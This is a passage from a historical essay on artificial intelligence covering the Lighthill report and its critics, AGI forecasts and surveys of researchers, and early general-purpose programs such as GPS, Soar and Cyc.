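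Lighthill found respectable achievements in A and C, though far fewer than researchers had hoped when they entered the field. He praised DENDRAL, a program that infers a chemical's structure from mass-spectrometer readings. It worked because its makers had studied that one problem in great detail, and he saw the same pattern wherever a program did well. General problem-solving programs had always been disappointing on actual problems. Even the hand-eye coordination that an octopus can learn had proved very hard to engineer. After twenty-five years of work, the best chess programs played at the level of English county club players, and masters beat them easily.

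He placed the general-purpose program, which he called the long-term goal of AI, in category B, and he found the evidence about it "wholly discouraging". In the terms introduced earlier, he thought AI had gained some depth but almost no breadth.

The hardest case for Lighthill was a program by Terry Winograd of MIT, which conversed in typed English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. It carried out commands, asked about ambiguous ones and answered questions about what it had done. Some researchers told Lighthill that it had revived their optimism. He admired the work but observed that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for a slow conversation about a few blocks.

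Lighthill was less neutral than the council's choice of an outsider implied. Agar shows that the council steered him at the outset, and that throughout his career he believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems. Someone with that belief was unlikely to value category B for its own sake. This is a good reason to be wary of his advice on funding, but less of a reason to doubt his account of what the programs could do, since his critics accepted most of that account.

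### Combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the disappointments. Suppose a program looks for a sequence of actions that solves a problem, with *b* choices at each of *d* steps. There are b^d possible paths, as in Papert's comparison of checkers with chess. With ten choices and six steps there are a million paths, and a computer that checks a million paths a second finishes in one second. With twelve steps it needs nearly twelve days, and with eighteen steps more than 30,000 years. A computer a thousand times as fast can look only three steps further in the same time.

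Lighthill was especially concerned about the effect of adding knowledge to a program. Additional facts give it more things to combine, so *b*, the number of choices at each step, grows as well. If *b* doubles from ten to twenty, the twelve-step problem has about 4 × 10^15 paths, and the search that took twelve days takes 130 years. A method that works well on a table of blocks can therefore be useless in a kitchen. This objection is much more specific than Dreyfus's because it explains why success in a small domain might not carry over to a large one.

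The usual remedy is a heuristic, a rule of thumb for ignoring unpromising choices. If a heuristic leaves three choices out of ten, the twelve-step problem shrinks from a trillion paths to 531,441, which the computer can search in about half a second. But somebody has to know which three to keep, and Lighthill pointed out that people had supplied this knowledge in every successful program. He wrote that in chess the computer contributed speed and reliability, while the intelligence came from people.

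Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied to Lighthill that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and that finding good heuristics was a large part of their subject. He admitted that nobody knew how to make a program create its own heuristics. But he thought Lighthill's doubts about programs with large stores of knowledge were almost an act of faith, since nobody could yet tell how much better heuristics would achieve.

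Sutherland's logic was sound. The formula shows that checking every path is hopeless for both brains and computers, but people still solve problems in kitchens, so there must be some way around the combinatorial explosion. Lighthill had shown that researchers had not found a general method by 1972.

### The replies

Sutherland proposed that B should stand for basic research. Its aim was to discover the mechanisms that can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they are economical and whether or not any animal uses them. He argued that most of the new ideas in A and C had come from this work, and that both would run short of ideas and trained people without it. But he thought British work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories, and he advised against spending a large sum on it at once.

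Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, compared robots to wind tunnels. The bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of birds is aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels. Michie thought that AI needed a comparable theory of intelligence, with robots as its test equipment. The comparison explains well why someone would build a machine that does nothing useful. But Michie also conceded part of Lighthill's case by admitting that the theory was still primitive.

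The other two commentators were closer to Lighthill. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thought that "AI" did not refer to anything definite enough to have a policy about. He doubted that there were many general principles for using heuristics, though he named one. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael had proved that a certain kind of search always finds the shortest route if it never overestimates the remaining distance. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, also at Edinburgh, valued AI chiefly for what it could reveal about human thought. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, places him firmly on Lighthill's side, although Longuet-Higgins had some sympathy with Sutherland's idea of basic AI.

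John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth meeting, published a longer reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He objected that the three categories left out what was, or should have been, the field's main scientific work, which was to study information and problem solving independently of applications and biology. He argued that the way to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on who is solving it. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors.

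McCarthy also disputed one of Lighthill's comparisons. Lighthill had noted that conventional engineering could already land an airliner automatically, without AI. McCarthy replied that this system had radio signals to follow and a runway guaranteed to be clear. An aeroplane that had to find a dirt strip by sight, tell it from a road and avoid the cows would need AI. He was right that this is a different kind of task, but he acknowledged that AI techniques were not nearly ready for such problems.

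McCarthy had bet £250 that chess programs would play better than experienced amateurs by 1978, and he lost. He expected that programs would need to recognise patterns and apply "chess ideas" to them to play at master level, so building such a program would teach researchers something about intelligence. Programs eventually played better than Lighthill had expected, but Deep Blue succeeded mainly through the fast search that McCarthy had thought insufficient, and researchers learned less from chess programs than he had hoped.

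McCarthy ended with his own criticisms of the field, some of them harsher than Lighthill's. He described a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which researchers make a computer do something new and report the result without explaining the mechanism. He also criticized researchers who worked only on theories they could already express mathematically. Every so often, he said, somebody invented a supposedly universal scheme for intelligence, such as the General Problem Solver, and made predictions that failed. He judged AI "only moderately successful" so far, with a rate of solid progress perhaps greater than that of most social sciences and less than that of many physical sciences.

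### What the report did to British research

Lighthill made no detailed recommendations about money, but according to Bushell, funding for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, describes a massive decade-long loss of confidence among British academics and a smaller one in the United States. Howe led Edinburgh's AI department for most of that time. By 1979 it had only four academic staff, as Williams (2024) notes. The number rose to fifteen after 1983, when the government began the Alvey Programme to support advanced information technology.

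Martin Lam, a former civil servant, suggests in *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990) that the Lighthill report, though a personal opinion, had so much effect because it offered a strong view to funders who had none of their own, particularly the great majority who had not read it. He had once served on a research funding board and a jury at the same time, and in both, sensible people without a view were grateful to anyone who expressed a strong one.

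The founders of the Edinburgh department had added to its problems by quarrelling for years about the aims of AI, and Howe believes that the council commissioned the review because it had heard about the quarrels. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by prompting a reorganisation. The department did produce good work in the lean years, including Edinburgh Prolog, a programming language that strongly influenced the Japanese government's large AI project of the 1980s.

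If funders stop paying for general-purpose research because a reviewer expects nothing from it, its later failure is poor evidence that the reviewer was right. But the British cuts can explain only a small part of why nobody anywhere built a general-purpose program in the following decades, because Michie had estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the British one.

Lam compared Lighthill's survey with what had happened by 1990 and judged it more right than wrong. Machines could read print but mostly not handwriting, as Lighthill had expected, and no system for recognising continuous speech had reached the market. Translation had gone better than he predicted. The European Commission was using a program called Systran, which conveyed the sense of official documents but once translated "satellite channel" as "Manche de satellite", using the French name for the English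 Channel.

The main commercial success was the expert system, a program that applies a human specialist's rules to one kind of problem. XCON, which configured computers for the manufacturer DEC, and a companion program together had some 20,000 to 30,000 rules. Lam concluded that such programs had pushed back the limits set by the combinatorial explosion. They did so because each was restricted to a narrow field, where Lighthill had expected progress.

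### Complaints from inside the field

Lighthill predicted that AI would split within twenty-five years, as each speciality grew closer to its own applications than to the rest of the field. By the mid-1990s senior researchers were describing a similar split, which they, unlike Lighthill, regretted.

Nilsson of Stanford University, who later proposed an employment test for machines, assessed the field in *Eye on the Prize* (1995). He recalled that AI had begun with the aim of building programs that could solve problems as generally as people do. Researchers had since turned to what he called performance programs, which are highly competent in one limited area. He thought this work was still useful because a general program could use specialised ones as tools, much as people do. He believed that the field was beginning to return to its original goal.

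McCarthy gave reasons for the turn in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, a 1996 lecture that he later published as an article. He said many researchers had redefined AI in ways that left people to do the hard parts, because progress had been slow and there was a demand to exploit what had already been discovered. He thought the hardest part was coping with what he called the common-sense informatic situation, in which nobody can list in advance the facts that may matter, as in Dreyfus's horse race. A chess program never faces this problem, because its designer has already decided which facts matter. Unlike Dreyfus, McCarthy thought researchers could solve the problem, largely by developing better formal logic.

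Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organisers, said in a 2003 speech at Boston University that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". He complained that the makers of expert systems had to start again for each new kind of problem because their programs accumulated no common sense. He also said that graduate students were wasting years soldering and repairing small robots. He made an exception for Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand. Minsky had a stake in the matter, having spent much of his career on approaches that had fallen out of favour.

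Minsky returned to the subject at the Dartmouth anniversary meeting of 2006. Correa da Silva, drawing on the philosopher James Moor's account, quotes Minsky's complaint that too many people in AI did what was popular and that they "publish only successes". Minsky thought that AI could not be a science until researchers published their failures too. Correa da Silva adds that few researchers were combining specialities, such as automated reasoning and machine learning, although doing so could reveal features of intelligence that they would not find within any one speciality.

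The incentives favour specialised work. A researcher who improves a speech recogniser can report a lower error rate within a year. A program that does twenty things badly will do worse than a specialised program on each of them, and its builder may have no accepted way to show that the attempt was worthwhile. McCarthy noticed an early form of this problem in the 1970s, when a newsletter printed the results of a computer chess tournament with no analysis of why the programs made their mistakes.

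The best defence of the specialists is their later work. Machine translation was the most notorious disappointment in Lighthill's survey, but in 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, and demonstrated it mainly on translation. Work on a narrow problem whose results could be scored had produced a crucial part of much broader systems. Nilsson's prediction has also partly held up, because language models now use calculators, search engines and other specialised programs as tools. But much of the models' breadth comes from training on varied text, which is not how he or McCarthy expected the field to achieve it.

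### The limits of looking back

In his reply to Lighthill, McCarthy listed several approaches that researchers had "explored and tentatively rejected", including random search and models based on simple automata. The word "tentatively" is important because a reviewer can find out which approaches people tried and gave up, but not whether those approaches would have worked with more time, better computers or one further idea.

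Neural networks are the clearest example. In the same reply, McCarthy considered the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that groups of brain cells learn by strengthening their connections. He wrote that twenty years' experience of programming machines made it implausible that such groups would learn much without additional organisation. Lam reported in 1990 that companies were selling artificial neural networks for narrow tasks, but that no experimental machine had nearly as many connections as the nervous system of the lowliest worm. Both accounts were fair descriptions of the work up to then, but neither man could have inferred from that work what much larger networks would do with better training methods and vastly more data.

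The problem is worse if, as Minsky complained, researchers report only their successes, because a reviewer who relies on the literature will not even get a complete list of what failed. Lighthill had spoken and written to many people and read their papers, but according to Michie he did not ask the leading Americans, including McCarthy and Minsky, for their views.

The field's professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published a broader review in March 2025. Its president, Francesca Rossi, convened a panel of researchers who wrote chapters on seventeen topics, including reasoning, evaluation and AGI. The panel also polled other researchers, and about three quarters of them doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The panel observed that AGI has no formal definition and that researchers have not agreed on a test for whether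 it has been achieved.

In 1973, Lighthill questioned whether general-purpose programs deserved any funding. The panel faced nearly the opposite situation, because by 2025 companies were spending enormous sums on systems meant to be general, almost all of them neural networks. One of the panel's chapters argues for continuing research on other approaches. The history of neural networks supports that advice, since they were once neglected too, but it is no guide to which of today's neglected approaches should be funded.

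## Predictions and polls of AI researchers

Predictions with dates are easier to check than reviewers' judgments about whether past work was leading anywhere, and AI researchers made several in the field's early years besides Turing's forecast for 2000. The most famous are by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first programs that proved theorems. In November 1957 Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the published version of the talk, contains four predictions for the next ten years.

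### Four predictions for 1967

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Deep Blue's victory came about thirty years late, in 1997. Simon was pleased, but disappointed that the machine had won mainly by brute force rather than by the selective search he had studied.

They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. When this came true depends on what counts as important and as discovering. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but a mathematician had thought of the conjecture. Simon and Newell had a looser idea of authorship. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* reports that the two men once listed their own program, the Logic Theorist,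 as co-author of a paper, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected.

Simon and Newell predicted that critics would accept a computer's musical compositions as having considerable aesthetic value. Nobody can say when this came true, because they didn't specify which critics, or how many. On a generous reading, it was nearly true when they predicted it. In a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon mentioned that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and that a competent judge had told him the results were aesthetically interesting.

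The last prediction was that most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or descriptions in words of what such programs are like. This had not come true by 1967. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which was sympathetic to Simon's ideas, had not simulated any thinking on its computer by 1969. Debugging and maintenance took up 56 of the 83 hours the machine ran in an average week. After personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s, psychologists accepted the general idea that thinking is a kind of computation, which is a weaker claim than the prediction.

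All four predictions missed their deadline, and only the one about chess came true on an undisputed date. In an e-mail exchange with Rapaport about the chess prediction (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon still called the four "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. His assessment is hard to accept because the predictions' main content was "within ten years", but it is more reasonable if he meant that computers eventually took up most of the activities he had named.

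None of the four predictions was about general intelligence. Simon gave no date for that, saying only that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future".

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon did give a date in another much-quoted prediction, that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. People usually quote it from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, dates it to 1960. Machines were still far from this in both 1980 and 1985, the two years when the prediction could have come due.

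Simon went on to say that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. Muehlhauser thinks that this context makes the claim less extreme than it sounds, but it doesn't soften the claim much. Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people can have it even if machines are better at everything. If a machine is ten times as productive as a person at accounting and twice as productive at digging, it may be more efficient to leave the digging to people, though the machine could do both. Simon could have expected people to keep working and still meant that machines would be able to do all of their work.

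Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved", with few parts of the intellect still beyond machines. By the mid-1990s, a generation later, Nilsson and McCarthy were complaining that most of the field had stopped working on the problem. Minsky was wrong, although "substantially" and "few" would have given him some room to argue. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts reaching ten years or more ahead and found that these were also often too vague to score.

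Critics also quote Minsky as saying in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. They probably shouldn't, because the quotation comes from an article in *Life* magazine, and Minsky denied having said it as soon as he saw it in print. The article also described a robot hurrying from office to office when it could barely get down a straight corridor, and gave Turing's first name as "Ronald".

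### Who shared the optimism

Simon and Minsky may not have been typical of their field. Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973 but notes in his study that most early publications said nothing about how soon human-level machines would arrive. He suggests that most researchers may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky and had less reason to write about the question, but he hasn't shown this.

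Some prominent researchers were skeptical. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1961 John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, listened to McCarthy and Minsky argue for optimism and replied that he was not at all converted. When Minsky offered to bet that a computer would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked whether he would live that long.

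The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that John McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years.

The earliest poll is from 1972. Donald Michie, the Edinburgh researcher who answered Lighthill, asked sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27 per cent said within twenty years, 32 per cent between twenty and fifty, and 42 per cent more than fifty. Simon's timetable was clearly a minority view by then. But the poll came after the disappointments over machine translation, so it can't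 show what the same people would have said in 1960.

About three fifths of the respondents expected human-level machines by 2022, so they were not pessimists by later standards either. That date was too early by most definitions, and they were not seeking publicity.

Very few predictions were published afterwards. Muehlhauser knew of only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. He concludes that the boom of the early 1980s was about commercial expert systems rather than general intelligence. Researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn each other about what had happened after the previous boom.

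### Twenty years away

An old joke says that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, had collected the predictions from the literature. Ninety-five included some indication of when a machine would match human mental abilities.

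The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint when someone gave a range, and the stated year when someone said when the chance would reach 50 per cent. He then calculated how many years after publication each predicted date fell. Thirty-four of the ninety-five predictions, or 36 per cent, were for 16 to 25 years after publication. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

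Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Their data did not support it, since only twelve of the fifty-five predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, was mistaken. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explained the mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The database did not record who was an expert. It had a column for how each prediction was justified, which included the label "expert authority", and they had apparently read this as a column for who had made the prediction. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good therefore appeared in both groups.

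Armstrong redid the count by occupation, this time looking at predictions between 10 and 25 years ahead. These made up 54 per cent of predictions by researchers working explicitly on AGI, 47 per cent of those by futurists, 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers and 13 per cent of those by everyone else. The joke therefore fits AGI researchers and futurists quite well, and other AI researchers less well.

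The database has other problems. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, removed duplicates, survey results and entries that seemed not to be about general AI, and added some predictions that the collectors had missed, which left sixty-five. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares these public statements with surveys of similar people and finds that the surveys tend to give dates about a decade later, presumably because people with exciting views have more reason to announce them. Muehlhauser adds that about 70 per cent of the sixty-five came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who knew each other in the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

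Public predictions of human-level AI have so far been too early, and enthusiasts have tended to place it a couple of decades away. A forecaster whose expected date stayed the same would say "twenty years" once and "ten years" a decade later. The database mostly records different people at different times, so it doesn't show that many individuals changed their expected dates, but the field as a whole did not converge on one.

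### Why a missed date says little about direction

Someone who predicts when general machine intelligence will arrive claims at least that the field's approach can produce it and that little work remains. If the date passes without it, at least one of those claims was false, but the missed date alone doesn't show which. Critics of AI nonetheless often cite these failed predictions as evidence that the field's approach was wrong.

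How much a missed date should count against a research path depends on how reliable the estimate of the time needed was. Suppose that in 1967 someone gave a 50 per cent chance that AI research was on a path to general intelligence. If it was, she gave a 60 per cent chance that a machine with general intelligence would exist by 1997, and if it was not, she gave no chance. When 1997 came without such a machine, Bayesian updating would have lowered her confidence in the path from 50 to about 29 per cent. If she had given only a 10 per cent chance of success by 1997 on the right path, her confidence would have fallen only to about 47 per cent.

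There were good reasons to doubt predictions of when AGI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala listed conditions under which experts tend to judge well, such as repeated tasks and quick feedback, and found that AI forecasting met almost none of them. Nobody had ever built an AGI, so forecasters had no earlier case to learn from. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind, meaning steady work whose length people can estimate fairly well, from insight, whose timing nobody can predict. If general intelligence needed even one new idea, a date based on the current rate of progress meant very little.

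Simon and Newell's chess prediction was badly wrong about the date but right about the direction, since computers were on a path to the championship all along. Many early researchers, however, had hoped for more than a champion. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which says the young researchers believed that the essence of great chess was the core of human intellect. If a program that worked like Deep Blue had won the title in 1967, as predicted, Simon would have been right about the date, but this belief would still have been wrong.

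However, each missed date should somewhat lower confidence in the predicted direction of progress, and a supporter who responds to every miss by adding twenty years is no longer making a testable claim. It is better to ask researchers about the direction itself.

### Polls about direction

The economist Robin Hanson informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfield had come in the previous twenty years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent, and few thought they had made no progress at all. At that rate, the whole distance would take between 200 and 400 years.

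Hanson's question asks people about work they know, but it assumes that the distance to human-level ability is known and can be divided into separate subfields. If one method can advance translation, programming and question answering together, as language models later did, adding up the past rates of separate subfields will give too late a date. The question also misses any general ability that belongs to no subfield.

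In 2006 the organisers of the Dartmouth anniversary meeting asked their audience, which included every surviving participant of the original workshop, for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". The wording echoes the 1955 proposal, and the question is about as close as any poll has come to asking whether Dartmouth's original goal was achievable. According to Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 50 of 123 people said more than fifty years, another 50 said never, and only nine expected it within twenty-five years.

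Müller and Bostrom's survey in 2012 and 2013 produced very different results. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 (31 per cent) responded. The groups were participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited living authors in the field. Participants in the AGI conferences, who were already committed to the goal of building AGI, gave 72 of the responses. Only 29 of the hundred most cited authors replied.

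The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they thought the probability of such a machine existing would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075 overall, and 2024, 2050 and 2070 among the leading authors. Seven people, or about 4 per cent, said that the probability would never reach 50 per cent.

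Some of the gap between this survey and the Dartmouth poll comes from who responded, and much of it probably comes from how the questions were worded. A machine could do most jobs as well as a typical worker without simulating every aspect of human intelligence. It might have no sense of humour, for example, or need far more training than a person.

Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to such a machine, mainly to get people thinking before they named a date. Respondents could choose more than one. Cognitive science came first with 48 per cent, followed by artificial neural networks with 40 per cent, faster hardware with 37 per cent and large datasets with 36 per cent. The last three are the main ingredients of today's language models, but none of them drew a majority, even though neural networks were already winning image-recognition contests in 2012.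 About a third of respondents chose methods that nobody had yet discovered, and 18 per cent said that no method would ever contribute.

If language models do lead to AGI, most of these respondents misjudged the route more than the date. If the approaches they favored turn out to be necessary, AGI may arrive later than the median prediction of 2040.

In the 2025 AAAI poll, 76 per cent of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough to produce general intelligence. This doesn't establish that three quarters of the field considered present systems a dead end, as critics who cite the figure imply. Someone may think that a language model needs a better memory, or a way of learning from experience after training, and still regard it as most of the solution. The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach, since using rewards to train models to reason through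 problems was new in 2024 and standard soon afterwards.

### Errors in the other direction

Early forecasters expected too much too soon. In recent years, however, adding a few decades to researchers' forecasts to correct for this would often have made them less accurate.

In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would reach a list of specific milestones. Levermore (2023) judged which of these machines had reached by March 2023. He concluded that the researchers were generally accurate about which areas would advance fastest. However, text generation and coding had progressed faster than they forecast, and game playing and robotics more slowly. Text generation and coding are useful in many kinds of work, so progress in them adds more to the breadth of what machines can do than progress in another game does.

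*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked, reports that the median date for general AI in a large survey of AI researchers moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 when the survey was repeated in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Such a large change in one year suggests that recent products had surprised many respondents, or at least that they did not hold their earlier views very firmly.

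The wording of the questions affected the forecasts even more than the new evidence did. The survey's median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A machine that outperformed people at every task should be able to do every job, and slow adoption by employers is unlikely to explain a gap of 69 years. Sarma and colleagues report that rephrasing a question can move the median by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

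These surveys are better evidence of how researchers' expectations are changing than of when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field still lacks resolved forecasts, or predictions whose outcomes are known, for checking how reliable its forecasters are. Researchers can get some within a few years from forecasts about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks used to compare systems. But the leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum to be told apart. A forecaster surprised by such a result learns that one kind of ability improved faster than expected, but still has to decide whether general intelligence requires it.

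## Programs built to be general, from the General Problem Solver to language models

People who try to build general intelligence, unlike those who forecast it, can't leave open what it requires. They have to decide what their program will contain from the start and what someone will have to add for each new task. The less that has to be added, the more general the program is. If a program needs weeks of hand-written code before it can attempt a second puzzle, most of the generality comes from the programmers.

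### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw developed the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957 from the Logic Theorist, their program for proving theorems. They wanted a single method that would work on many kinds of problem and resemble the way people solve them. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described GPS.

The General Problem Solver (GPS) uses a method called means-ends analysis. It compares the present situation with the desired one, picks the most important difference, and looks up an action that reduces differences of that kind. If the action isn't possible yet, GPS sets the goal of making it possible and applies the same procedure to that goal.

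The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is a good example. Three discs sit on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The player has to get them all to peg C, moving one disc at a time and never putting a disc on top of a smaller one. Means-ends analysis goes like this:

1. The large disc is on A and should be on C. Moving it there requires the other two discs to be on B.
2. The medium disc is on A and now needs to be on B. Moving it there requires the small disc to be on C.
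3. Nothing prevents that, so GPS moves the small disc to C and the medium disc to B.
4. The small disc is now in the large disc's way, so GPS moves it to B and then moves the large disc to C.
5. The medium disc still has to get to C, which requires the small disc to be on A. GPS moves the small disc to A, the medium disc to C, and the small disc to C.

GPS solves the puzzle in seven moves, the fewest possible, without trial and error. It works so well because a person has given it a ranking that puts the largest disc first. With the opposite ranking, GPS would move the small disc to C first and then have to keep taking it off again.

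Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed what a person had to give GPS before it could start on a problem: a test for recognising a solution, terms for describing situations, a set of actions with the conditions for using them, a set of differences with tests for detecting them, and a table showing which actions reduce which differences. Preparing this information for a problem such as the Tower of Hanoi already requires a person to do much of the thinking.

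In the early versions, much of this information was program code. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) gives the size of each part. The core, which made no reference to any particular subject, took up about 4,700 words of computer memory. The part for symbolic logic took another 2,100, and the part for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle took 900. In that puzzle, six people cross a river in a boat for two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank.

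More than five years after the first GPS, this version could handle only these two subjects. Newell wrote that adding another "still requires an intimate knowledge of the way GPS works". He advised programmers to take an existing subject and work out what each part should become in the new one. His checklist for logic had eighteen entries. His example of a new subject was trigonometry, which people had worked through by hand but not yet run on the program.

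### Eleven tasks

George Ernst, working with Newell, then modified GPS so that a person could describe a new task in a standard notation. The main difficulty was representation (Ernst and Newell, 1967, *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*). A notation has to be rich enough to express many kinds of task, but a richer notation makes it harder for one fixed method to find the differences and act on them.

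Ernst and Newell reported the full test in their 1969 book *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*. They gave the program eleven tasks. Six were puzzles about moving or measuring things: missionaries and cannibals, the Tower of Hanoi, a father and two sons crossing a river, a monkey pushing a box to reach bananas, three coins to turn over, and water jugs. The other five were symbolic integration, a proof in logic, parsing a sentence, continuing a series of letters, and the bridges of Königsberg.

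The Königsberg bridges puzzle asks for a walk that crosses each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler proved in 1736 that there is no such walk, by counting how many bridges meet at each piece of land. The General Problem Solver could only keep trying routes, because it could not set aside the problem as given and look for a reason that every route fails. Simon wrote in 1973 that ingenuity generally requires moving from the original description of a problem to a different one.

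Eleven kinds of task was impressive breadth for a 1960s program, but there was little depth, since most of the examples were small enough for a patient schoolchild to solve. The program's name also raised expectations. A course exercise at Calvin University quotes the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that the name had caused "a lot of needless excitement and distraction". He thought GPS should have been called "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

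Simon accepted that structuring a problem is often most of the work, but he and Newell denied that it is the only real work. They argued that if it were, only the first problem of a given kind would be difficult, because the same structure would serve for all the rest. This is a good reply to the claim that GPS solved nothing, but it doesn't support the claim that GPS was general, because generality depends on how a system handles the first problem of a new kind.

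Simon also saw no reason to think that poorly defined problems needed new techniques. An architect designing a house, for example, has no exact test for a good design and no complete list of possible materials. Simon thought a program could handle such a task with familiar methods if it could draw on a very large memory of relevant information, but no such memory was available in 1973.

Newell spent much of his later career working on the inflexibility of these early programs, according to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024). One result was Soar, which Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986) presented as a step toward a system that could perform "the full range of cognitive tasks" and learn about them. When Soar got stuck, it created a subgoal, solved it, and stored the result as a new rule so that it would not get stuck there again. This gave it a kind of lasting learning that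 GPS lacked, but people still had to write its initial rules for each task.

### Cyc

In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to build the large memory by hand. He thought that AI programs failed outside their specialities because they lacked the everyday knowledge that people never bother to write down, such as the fact that a person can't be in two places at once. His project, Cyc, employed people to state such facts in formal logic, and a separate inference engine combined them to answer questions. The knowledge was the general part of Cyc, since any later application could use it.

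Ordinary facts turned out to need many qualifications. Lenat told a story in which Cyc had been given the facts that people have no electrical parts and that Fred was shaving with an electric razor. The program treated Fred and his razor as one object, concluded that this object had electrical parts, and asked whether Fred was still a person while shaving. Facts that are true in different contexts can also contradict each other. For example, vampires do not exist, but in fiction Dracula is a vampire. Lenat's team therefore divided Cyc's facts into contexts called microtheories, each of which only had to be internally consistent.

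In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc, his store of rules and facts, would need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. When he died in 2023, it held tens of millions of rules and facts and had taken about 2,000 person-years. Turing's 1950 estimate for writing an intelligent program by hand comes to 3,000 person-years, and Cyc is the closest anyone has come to trying it.

Lenat expected that after about a decade Cyc would know enough to learn most of the rest by reading. It never reached that point, and people kept writing its knowledge themselves. His company sold applications to hospitals, businesses and government agencies, but specialists usually had to add more knowledge for each one. It is hard to say how good the system became. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who were sympathetic to its aims, observed in a 2015 article on common-sense reasoning that nobody had published a systematic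 evaluation of it.

Cyc's failure to take off suggests that the supply of everyday facts has no natural end, as Dreyfus had argued in 1965, and that a person has to work out how each new fact fits with the others. It does not prove that explicit knowledge is useless.

### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

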